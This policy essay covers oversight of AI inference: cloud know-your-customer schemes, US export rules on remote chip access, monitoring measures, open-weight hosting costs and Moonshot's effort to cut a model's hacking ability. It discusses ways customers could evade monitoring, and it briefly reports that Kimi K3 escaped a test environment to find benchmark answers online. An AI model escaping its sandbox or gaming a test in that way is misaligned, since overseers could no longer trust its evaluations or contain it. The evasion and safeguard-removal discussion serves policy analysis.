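The scheme resembles the rules that make banks identify their customers and watch for money laundering. It would apply only to customers who use enough compute to build or run the most advanced models. Companies with their own data centers, such as Meta, would have the same duties, so a developer couldn't avoid the rules by using its own hardware. In many cases the cloud company would share its records only if a legal demand or a violation required it to. A government might also require automatic reports of very large training runs.

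Cloud companies already have much of the information they would need. They know what each customer pays for and have basic technical data on how it uses the hardware. Heim and colleagues conclude that a cloud company could "likely" tell large-scale training from large-scale inference and calculate how much compute each used. Without access to a customer's code and data, it could not tell what data the customer trained on, whether the customer ran a particular safety test, or what users asked the model.

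This is plausible because the two kinds of job differ in how they use chips over time, as well as in their internet traffic. Demand for a public service rises and falls during the day, as DeepSeek's did, while a large training run usually keeps the same chips working together for weeks.

Some work would still be hard to classify, such as running a finished model around the clock to generate training data. Internet traffic would be a better clue than chip activity in this case, because the answers don't go to the public. A deceptive customer could generate false traffic or change its working pattern, and Heim and colleagues list resistance to such evasion as an unsolved problem. Their claim that workloads can "likely" be classified is therefore too optimistic for deceptive customers, though it is reasonable for honest ones.

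Heim and colleagues' definition of a cloud company also leaves out services that sell access to ready-made models, though they say the same four jobs could be extended to them. These services are among the most useful to a regulator interested in deployment because they record accounts and tokens as well as hardware.

The United States began to build part of this scheme in 2023, when President Biden ordered the Commerce Department, in Executive Order 14110, to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. His Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, wanted to stop malicious users from renting chips in American data centers, according to ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*. The reporting duty covered training, so it would not have applied to a foreign company that only served a model to the public. President Trump revoked the order in January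 2025.

The rules that have since taken effect are narrower. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which sets conditions for selling certain chips to China. The rule requires the recipient to run "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep out unauthorised remote users. In November, BIS also told data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to check who owns their customers. Neither rule makes cloud companies report how much inference their American customers run.

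### The US rule on remote use of advanced chips

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion that export controls didn't cover renting out computing capacity. BIS repeated this position in 2014.

A new rule narrowed that exception on November 19, 2026. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed BIS to issue the rule and helped to write it. The official text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license when all of the following are true:

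1. Someone exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country.
2. The chips are for a data center that gives a company "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of computing power.
3. That company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China.
4. The person sending the chips has "knowledge" of this use, which in US export law includes being aware that it is highly probable.

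The legal duty falls on whoever sends or transfers the chips, not on the Chinese company that rents them. If a data center starts renting to such a company after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must get a license. BIS decides on applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

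Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) as the threshold for a significant volume. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s or 300 GB200s.

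If a data center in Japan rents 200 GB200s to a Chinese developer, the total is about 8 million TPP, and the end-use rule doesn't require a license. If the developer rents another 150, the total rises to about 14 million and the operator needs a license, even if all the chips arrived in Japan years earlier for other customers.

The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, almost exactly the 759 that the earlier calculation gave for a chatbot with 10 million daily users. A Chinese company could therefore run a substantial chatbot from one foreign data center without reaching the threshold. If users worked with agents as heavily as Meta's employees do, 760 H100s would serve only about 67,000 people with good caching, or 9,000 with none. These figures assume a model the size of DeepSeek V3, and newer chips could serve several times as many people for the same TPP.

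The threshold applies to a single data center or to a group of "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster explains that sites count as linked if they share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a unified whole. Such a limit restricts training more than serving, because a large training run needs many chips working together, while a public service can run separate copies of the model in separate places. A company that needed 3,000 H100s for serving could rent 750 from each of four unrelated operators and stay below the threshold at every one. The sites might count as linked, however, if the company connected them to balance traffic.

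According to the official summary, the rule is meant to hinder the training of advanced models, but its text also covers "running" them. BIS decides case by case, so it could allow a Chinese company to rent chips to serve models but not to train them. To enforce that distinction, it would need workload checks like those Heim and colleagues propose.

Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". BIS's guidance from earlier in 2026 was more lenient and let legitimate data-center operators keep using their chips "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

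A second part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the required reports are made. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions.

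The effects reported so far are on model development. The Business Times' sources say that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes the same reporting, says that Moonshot rents chips for training and prefers overseas suppliers. Neither article describes any reduction in service for existing Kimi users. The forecast comes from unnamed sources one week after the rule took effect.

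The rule's effect will be hard to isolate because American developers were restricting distillation at the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the two pressures together. Z.AI had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but The Business Times' source said the new chip restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later.

The chips still exist under the rule, and much of the same hardware may soon serve other models as Asian data centers look for American tenants. The rule also causes diplomatic friction. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures before it took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

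### Which measures are ready to use

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari uses documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon to rate twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference.

| Readiness | Measures |
|---|---|
| Usable now: monitoring | Counting tokens per request; counting cached and reasoning tokens separately; recording which region served a request; identifying accounts and tracing their requests |
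| Usable now: verification | Signing agents' tool calls; reporting the results of capability tests; recording the sources a model retrieved; inspecting its written reasoning |
| Usable now: enforcement | Controlling access for each deployment; filtering outputs; restricting where inference runs; limiting request rates; requiring permission for agents' actions; isolating the tools they use; an off-switch |
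| Two to three years away | Logging which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses, to identify the type of work; secure hardware that proves which model ran |
| Five to ten years of research | Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer; hardware certificates for each answer |
| Speculative | Using the energy and cost of each request as a regulatory signal |

Fifteen of the twenty measures are in the first three rows. "Usable now" means that a major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use, not that a regulator could rely on it. For example, the record of the serving region shows where the provider sent a request but doesn't prove which chips processed it.

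Most of the fifteen measures rely on records and controls that companies already need for billing, security and preventing abuse. Those that would let an outsider check a company's claims without trusting the company are among the furthest from use. A regulator could therefore soon demand token counts, customer identities and a working off-switch, but it would have little protection against false records. Ansari finds that no measure is adequate against a state-level operator with advanced capabilities.

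The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the measures and agreed on five, but placed signed tool calls and the inspection of written reasoning one step further from use.

The "speculative" rating for energy monitoring seems too pessimistic. Ansari acknowledges that data centers already have power meters and that providers could choose to publish the data. Google has measured the energy used by its median Gemini prompt, so at least one company can make a related measurement.

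*The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi) proposes three additions to the EU's guidance for general-purpose models. Developers would declare the most reasoning a model may do in one call, test its dangerous capabilities at that limit, and store its reasoning from high-risk uses for auditors to inspect. A regulator could also lower the declared limit to restrict the model without shutting it down. The limit would apply only where the provider controls the hardware, and an agent could get around it by making more calls.

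### Objections to central control

**Users can split their work among providers.** A person can open accounts with several developers, and a company can rent from several clouds, so that each provider sees only a harmless-looking part. Customer identification helps if one authority can combine the providers' records, but it helps less if customers use shell companies or some countries refuse to take part. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because the work could otherwise move to places with weaker rules.

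**Harmful use may be too small to notice.** An attacker who generated 10 million tokens a day would use about 4% of one H100 at the speed measured in the SGLang test. Nobody could tell this apart from ordinary traffic using hardware records. The developer is much more likely to notice because it can look at what an account is doing, which is how Anthropic found the espionage group. A cloud company's records are suited to finding large operations but are unlikely to reveal small ones.

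**Monitoring threatens privacy.** Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme concerns a few large companies, and that privacy laws such as the EU's mostly protect individuals. This is a good answer for records of how many chips a developer rents, but it doesn't cover the developer's own monitoring, which may involve reading what individual people write.

Storing logs for less time protects users but also limits investigations. OpenAI normally keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for 30 days, and Google keeps its logs for 90. OpenAI also lets some customers opt out of having their content stored. The records may therefore no longer exist if an investigation begins six months after an attack.

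**A central off switch concentrates power.** A government that can cut off a dangerous model can also threaten to cut off a developer that criticises it. Supporters can fairly reply that developers and cloud companies can already shut down a service without public explanation. A law could at least require published reasons, an expiry date and a quick court appeal for each shutdown. These protections depend on independent courts, so the case for giving a government this power is much weaker in countries without such courts.

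**A central switch creates a single point of failure.** Heim and colleagues warn that an attack on a large AI deployment could shut down dozens of critical services across a country. A mistaken shutdown order could do the same. Hospitals and other essential users can arrange to switch to another provider, but this works only if few customers need to switch at once. If two equally large services each use 80% of their capacity at peak and one shuts down then, the other has room for only a quarter of the displaced traffic.

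A shutdown plan should specify who gets the remaining capacity. If essential users make up 5% of traffic and the fault is in the newest model, the developer could keep an older model running for them on roughly 5% of its fleet. If the fault is in the developer's own systems, the older model may fail too, and essential users would need capacity reserved with a different company.

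## How to work out who can run a model with public weights

The minimum hardware needed to run an open-weight model depends mostly on memory, because the chips must hold all the weights to produce any tokens. Whether running the model makes economic sense depends on how many people share the hardware.

### How much memory a model needs

The weights take up a predictable amount of space:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

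At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 500 GB. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) adds about 20% for working memory, which brings the total to 600 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory between them, so they could barely hold such a model. By the same calculation, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 5 GB and fits on a laptop or a recent high-end phone.

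Real files can be larger than the formula predicts. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and should take 1,400 GB at 4 bits, but the cloud company Hyperstack measured 1,561 GB. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, Moonshot compressed the weights in groups of 32, which requires a scaling factor for each group, and left the attention layers and some other parts uncompressed. A server with eight B200s has 1,536 GB of memory, which is enough for the predicted size, but Spheron, which rents out chips, calculates that the server is about 25 GB short of what K3 needs.

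The table gives the needs of three recent open-weight models.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Size of files | Smallest server | Price per million tokens, input / output | Tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 1,561 GB | 8 B300s | $2 / $10 | 111 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 865–960 GB | 8 H200s | $1.74 / $3.48 | 199 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | 160 GB | 4 H100s | $0.14 / $0.28 | 266 |

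Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Its row gives K3's size, hardware and speed, which should be close because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with further training. The hardware and speed come from *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. The price comes from Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026).

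The DeepSeek prices are the release prices listed by 4o4 AI. V4.1 Flash, which replaced V4-Flash in September, costs $0.15 and $0.60 outside peak hours and twice that at peak, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026).

The DeepSeek speeds are less reliable than Kimi's because they come from *Self-Hosting V4*, an unofficial guide whose speeds are for better chips than the minimum and which doesn't give the number of users. The guide also recommends a single H200 for V4-Flash, but the model as DeepSeek released it wouldn't fit, because an H200 has 141 GB of memory and Lambda puts the smallest official version at about 146 GB. Spheron's minimum of four H100s uses an 8-bit version, because the H100 can't calculate directly in the 4-bit format.

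Some people run V4-Flash at home anyway. In *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one user describes running it on a Spark, a small desktop machine with 128 GB of memory. The setup was workable for one person, but several requests at once quickly overloaded it. To fit the model in that memory, the user must have compressed it to less than 3.6 bits per weight, which risks worse answers.

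### Why running a model alone is wasteful

In Epoch AI's idealised calculation for Kimi K2.6, a 72-chip rack produces about 1,150 tokens per second when serving one request and 667,000 when serving a full batch. The rack costs roughly the same to rent either way, so each token costs about 580 times as much for a single request as it does in a full batch.

An eight-chip server has a ninth of the rack's memory speed and arithmetic speed. It generates 128 tokens per second for a lone request and 74,000 for a full batch of about 870 requests, so the ratio is still 580. The full batch would fit in memory, since its KV cache and the weights together take under 800 GB of the server's roughly 1,500 GB. The result also applies to AMD's MI355X, because its published speeds are almost the same.

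The ideal calculation overstates how much data the server must read for a lone user. It assumes that the server reads all 500 GB of weights for every token, but one request needs only the 32 billion active parameters, or 16 GB. Eight chips could read that 4,000 times a second, which would cut the ratio to about 19. However, the fixed delay of 5 ms per token limits any single request to 200 tokens per second unless the server uses speculative decoding.

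The last two rows of this table use Epoch AI's corrections for the lone request and the best measurements given earlier for the full batch, counting only output tokens.

| Kimi K2.5 or K2.6 on | One request, tokens/s | Full batch, tokens/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72-chip rack, ideal | 1,150 | 667,000 | 580 |
| Eight chips, ideal | 128 | 74,000 | 580 |
| 72-chip rack, realistic | 196 | 101,000 | 515 |
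| Eight B200s, realistic | 171 | 3,500 | 20 |

The figure of 580 is therefore about right for a rack but much too high for a small server. A small server lacks a rack's fast links, so it never gets very efficient with many users and wastes less when it has only one. Mazurek and Schreiber cite results from Perplexity, an AI search company, whose output per server rose as it linked more servers together.

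Tests of Kimi K3 show a similar pattern. vLLM measured 111 tokens per second for one user on eight GB300 chips, and more than 2,000 per chip per second when many users shared the hardware. Eight shared chips therefore process about 144 times as many tokens as eight chips serving one user, or generate about 16 times as many if the 2,000 figure includes eight input tokens for every output token. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3, although eight can hold it.

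The extra cost to a lone user is smaller than these ratios suggest. Spheron rented out eight B300s for $53.92 an hour in November 2026. At 111 tokens per second, that is $135 per million output tokens. Speculative decoding raised the speed to 331 tokens per second, which lowers the cost to $45. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot would charge $26 for a million output tokens and 8 million uncached input tokens. A user who keeps the server busy all the time pays roughly two to five times Moonshot's price. Someone who rents it all day but uses it for only two hours pays twelve times as much per token as that user.

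It is harder to compete with the developer on cheap models. Spheron estimated in June that running V4-Flash on four H200s producing 1,000 tokens per second cost $1.98 per million tokens, seven times what DeepSeek charged for output.

None of this stops someone who needs only a few thousand answers and wants to keep the questions private. Renting the eight B300s for a day costs about $1,300. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which an open-weight model did expert-level security work for roughly $1,000 each time. High cost per token discourages mass use on small servers, but it does little to stop a small group with a valuable purpose.

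### One service compared with a thousand hosts

Suppose a million people each send ten messages a day to a model the size of DeepSeek V3, as the chat users in the earlier examples did. They could all use one service, or be spread over 1,000 hosts with 1,000 users each.

One service needs about 76 H100s by the earlier method, including spare capacity for the busiest hour. That estimate assumes speeds that SGLang's developers reached with a group of 96 chips, so 96 is a safer number. Each small host needs a whole copy of the model, which takes eight H200s according to Solaiman and colleagues.

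| | One service | 1,000 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 96 | 8,000 |
| Cost of chips at early 2025 prices | $2.4 million | $256 million |
| Cost per user | $2.40 | $256 |
| Share of chip time needed for the work | 40% | 0.5% |
| Answers in progress, on average | 1,000 | 1 per host |
| Power at full load | 140 kilowatts | 12 kilowatts per host |

Each small host would need to produce only 58 tokens per second on average. If it generates each answer at that speed, it will have an average of one answer in progress. With requests arriving at random, the server would be idle about 37% of the time (e⁻¹) and handling one or two answers for most of the rest.

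Demand also fluctuates more, relative to its average, for small hosts. When requests arrive independently, the number in progress varies by about the square root of its average. That is 3% for a service that averages 1,000 answers in progress and 100% for a host that averages one.

Newer chips would not remove the gap, because the single service could also switch to them and use fewer chips. vLLM (2026) reports that two chips with 288 GB of memory each can hold a DeepSeek model of this kind at 4 bits, so the thousand hosts would need 2,000 chips instead of 8,000.

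Heavier use makes small hosts much more practical. One Meta employee takes about as much chip time as 150 of these chat users when the cache supplies most of the input. A company with 1,000 such employees would need nearly six chips running around the clock at SGLang's speeds, and more at the busiest hour or on a less efficient server, so it could keep a server or two busy. If agents become common in offices, many medium-sized companies could run their own models without wasting much hardware.

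The hosts would be harder to find than the single service, mainly because an investigator would have to identify and question each of the 1,000 separately. The single service is visible because a million people know its name and one company keeps the accounts. The difference in hardware matters less, since an eight-chip server draws about as much power as a home car charger, and even the 96 chips would fit in a small part of an ordinary data center.

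When people run models on their own devices, there may be no hosting company to question. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on consumer hardware, where cloud companies can't monitor them. People have already bought their laptops and phones for other reasons, so a device that sits idle for most of the day wastes no money spent on AI. Large hosts therefore have a cost advantage only for models too big for the devices people already own.

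### Who hosts open-weight models

Many customers pay a model's developer to run it even though they could download it. Huxiu, citing Bloomberg, reports that Moonshot's annualised revenue passed $1 billion by August 2026, up from $300 million in June. Some of that revenue probably comes from apps and subscriptions rather than from the models alone, but it is good evidence that developers still have a role as hosts after they make the weights public.

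Cloud companies are the main alternative. CoreWeave runs K3 for customers on GB300 racks, and vLLM lists Alibaba Cloud, Baseten, DigitalOcean and Modal among its partners for serving the model. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by the smaller host Umans AI, describes serving K3 on 16 B300s from its release day, without any deal with Moonshot.

Umans AI runs at least some of its servers on Amazon's cloud, so it isn't as independent as it looks. An assessor who finds fifty companies offering a model should ask whose chips they use, because they may rely on a handful of cloud companies. Public cloud regions with AI chips are also concentrated geographically. A 2024 study that Gomes cites found them in only 30 countries, with 49 in China and the United States and 52 in the rest of the world.

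Hosts that operate openly need permission as well as hardware, though a licence does little to restrain someone willing to break it in secret. DeepSeek released V4-Flash under the MIT licence, a standard licence with few conditions. Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3, so a commercial host has to check the terms.

Hosts also don't all depend on American chips. *Self-Hosting V4* lists Huawei's Ascend 910C as an option for V4-Pro. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's statement is stronger evidence than a list of compatible hardware because it concerns a public service in use. It doesn't show what fraction of DeepSeek's traffic runs on Huawei chips or how efficiently they handle it.

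The best-known rankings of model use come from OpenRouter. DeepSeek V3 was the most widely used open-weight model there in July 2025, according to Mazurek and Schreiber. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes the use of open models as highly concentrated in a few. But OpenRouter counts only the tokens that pass through it, so a model's share there isn't a reliable measure of its share of all AI use. OpenRouter's customers are mostly people who want to switch easily between models, and its data leaves out companies that run models on their own servers and the vast number of people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly.

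Download counts are a worse guide to the number of users, since they can be far above or far below it. K3 comes in 96 files, so anyone counting its downloads has to decide what counts as one. The number of models is no better. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had more than two million by 2025, but many were modified versions of other models, and a model can be listed there without anyone using it.

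An assessor who needs to measure actual use should ask the largest hosts how many tokens they have served. The total will leave out use on private servers and personal devices, so it is a minimum.

### How soon frontier performance reaches a desktop

A model as capable as the best closed model can run on a home computer only after two delays. Someone has to publish weights that good, and they have to be made small enough for the computer to run.

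Epoch AI estimates that comparable open-weight models follow the best models of 2026 by four months on average, though the delay has sometimes been much longer. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index, scored about the same as GPT-5 had nine months earlier.

The estimated lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows a similar gap. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But it ranked only 13th overall, though first among open-weight models, in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real sessions with users, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

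These delays end when the weights are released, but the best models still need an expensive server. K3.1 Pro would have to shrink about twelvefold to fit in the Spark's 128 GB. For ordinary tasks, a model nearly as good may run on a powerful desktop within months of the larger model's release, though the hardest tasks would still need a server. DeepSeek released V4-Flash alongside V4-Pro at less than a fifth of the size, and Lambda notes that Pro was better mainly at factual knowledge and the most complex agent work.

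Ordinary laptops are further behind, since one with 16 GB of memory would need a model about a tenth the size of V4-Flash. If the size needed for a given ability halved every six months, a tenfold reduction would take another 20 months. If it halved every three months, the reduction would take 10. Both rates are only illustrations. To forecast when a particular ability will reach personal devices, an assessor should test the best small models on that task every few months, because an average across many tests can hide a large gap on that task.

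## How to judge what control remains after weights are public

A developer can't take back weights it has published, so it's best to assess an open release before it happens. Afterwards the developer still controls its own service, and other companies control some of the ways people find and run the model. Those controls can greatly affect ordinary use by millions of people but do very little to stop a few determined attackers.

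### What the developer gives up

| Power | While only the developer serves the model | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the model | The developer takes it off its servers | Existing copies keep working |
| Forcing an update | Everyone gets the new version | Each host decides whether to switch |
| Seeing how people use it | The developer has records of accounts and requests | The developer sees only its own service |
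| Closing accounts | The offender loses access | The offender moves to another host or a private server |
| Relying on safeguards | Users can't change the weights or the filters around them | Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards |

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these losses are permanent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can, for example, train this behaviour out of later models, but not out of the copies of K3 that other people hold.

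Some safeguards are separate programs on the developer's servers, such as a filter that checks each request, and a private host doesn't have to run them. Others, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, come from training, which people who have the weights can often undo cheaply. They may not even need to, since safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of two open-weight models in mid-2026, and K3.1 Pro refused none of the simulated attacks in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). An assessor should therefore assume that a published model will do anything it is able to do.

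Gomes objects that closed models have the same weakness, because researchers have also removed safeguards from an OpenAI model that customers could adapt. But OpenAI can inspect or delete an adapted copy on its own servers, while a developer that releases its weights can't do this to copies other people have downloaded.

### What other companies and governments can still do

Large hosts keep most of the powers in the table over their own customers, such as looking for abuse, closing accounts or dropping the model. Few people can afford the server that K3.1 Pro needs, so most will use it through a host. If ten hosts carried 95% of its traffic and all ten dropped it, nearly all ordinary use would stop, at least for a while. But an attacker would need only one of the remaining hosts, or a rented server, to use the model.

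Model libraries, the sites where developers post weights, can delete the files. They can also make a model harder to set up by removing the instructions on its page. The Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, for example, provides ready-made commands for running it. But a library would have to act quickly, because people who already have a copy can post it elsewhere. K3.1 Pro's files, at about 1,561 GB, take three and a half hours to download at 1 gigabit per second and less than a day at 145 megabits per second. A 5 GB model takes seven minutes at 100 megabits per second.

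App stores can remove an app that uses the model, which matters mostly for people who would never install a model themselves. In February 2025 DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea at the request of the country's privacy regulator. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, and DeepSeek's weights stayed online.

Licences and liability laws work only on people and companies that have something to lose. Moonshot can sue a commercial host that breaks K3.1 Pro's licence. Gomes adds that under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a company that deploys a modified model can be liable for the harm it causes.

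Export controls on American chips limit who can run the largest models, but some hosts can use Huawei's instead. Huawei's Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems support K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode.

Gomes proposes building the controls into chips. A chip could prove what kind of job it was running, and would limit jobs that lacked such proof. This is the only proposal here that could work on private servers, but it wouldn't affect the millions of chips already in use. Both American and Chinese chip makers would have to adopt it, and Gomes accepts that it raises civil-liberties problems.

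The developer's best opportunity for control is before publication, when it can still choose what to train the model on, who tests it, and whether to release it.

### How Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability

Moonshot began serving K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API on October 23, 2026, and published the weights about twelve days later. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming material.

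Moonshot then tested models on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
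| K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing this comparison with and without a safety measure, which few developers do. But the measure had little effect. Without the removals, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and the removals reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

Even that may be partly luck. The four scores exactly match solving 19, 18, 17 and 7 tasks out of 21. If the test had 21 tasks, rather than some multiple of 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removals, which could easily happen by chance. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 is much too large to be chance.

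An attacker could also make up the difference with more attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the released model would succeed on 42.5% of single attempts, and its score with five attempts would exceed the other version's score with three. But real tasks vary in difficulty, and the released model might fail some of them no matter how many attempts it gets.

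According to Maier, Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid advancing the hacking ability of the best models overall, including closed ones. Moonshot said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Constantin describes a stricter aim of not advancing what freely available models can do. The released model met both aims on Moonshot's own test because it scored below DeepSeek's model.

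AISI's results, published on December 8, are consistent with the first aim but not the second. On three simulated networks, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June, a level no open-weight model had reached before. Breaking into a network takes a long series of steps, and exploiting a flaw is only one of them. Removing security material probably did little to weaken the planning and persistence that K3.1 Pro learned from other long tasks.

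The earlier government tests of K3 had been reassuring. NIST published its *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, about a week before Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading US models.

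Three months later, Moonshot had turned the same model into K3.1 Pro by training it further. Few others could afford that much training, but anyone with K3's weights was free to try. Testing a model on its release date therefore gives a lower bound on how capable it can become with further training.

### Whether heavy inference makes open weights matter less

In his Forethought essay, Ord also argued that open weights become both less useful and less dangerous if a model needs a lot of inference for each task. A developer pays for training once, and everyone who downloads the weights benefits from it for free, but each user has to pay for inference. The more a model's ability depends on inference, the less the developer gives away by publishing it. Ord applied the same reasoning to theft, since someone who steals the weights still has to pay to run them.

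Models now use far more inference on hard tasks, so recent evidence can test both halves of the claim. On usefulness, Ord compared a model that needs heavy inference with an equally good one that got its ability from training alone, but a customer is more likely to compare an open-weight model with a closed one that also needs heavy inference. By that comparison, open weights look attractive. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated an average cost of $6.12 for Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks where Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

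The half about danger holds up less well. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though spending that much doesn't guarantee success. V4-Pro's figure works out to just over a cent per million tokens, so it must assume that a host charges almost nothing for cached text. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro cost about $42 per successful run on the newer and better-defended networks.

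Even a hundredfold increase in inference would raise that to only $4,200. The criminal who used Claude Code for extortion in 2025 sometimes demanded more than $500,000, so a 1% chance of being paid would be worth $5,000. At the rates given earlier, falling prices would also offset a hundredfold increase within about two years.

Ord pointed out that users can spend a thousand times the normal amount of inference on one hard problem and very little on everything else. An attacker with one valuable target can do the same, so high inference costs mainly limit the number of attacks. At $42 each, a hundred successful runs cost $4,200 and a million cost $42 million.

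Two papers from early 2026 suggest that heavy inference could even make open weights matter more. Grogan (*The End of the Foundation Model Era*, 2026) writes that a small model with enough inference can beat a larger one on reasoning tasks. Gomes describes how developers now publish small models with official instructions for running them on ordinary computers, which lets countries without AI chips use and adapt them. If more inference can make up for smaller size, more AI capability will end up on hardware that nobody monitors.

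Slow home computers are less of an obstacle than they seem. In the recorded coding sessions described earlier, the model typically read about 200 tokens for each one it wrote. At that ratio, a run of 100 million tokens includes about 500,000 tokens of output. A home computer that wrote 20 tokens a second would take about seven hours to produce that output, plus the time to read new text.

But extra inference can only make up for a smaller model to a point. In AISI's 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and more tokens didn't get it further. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. A model small enough for a laptop would probably stall sooner.

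Real attacks also count against Ord's claim about danger. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The cost of inference did not deter them. Ord's argument still applies to reach, because serving a computationally demanding model to millions of people remains expensive even when the weights are free.

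### The case for release

An organisation that depends on a closed model can lose access to it through a price rise, a rule change or a dispute with the developer. If it has its own copy of the weights, it can keep using the same version for as long as it has suitable hardware. GPT-4o's most attached users would have had less reason to protest when it was withdrawn if they had been able to do this.

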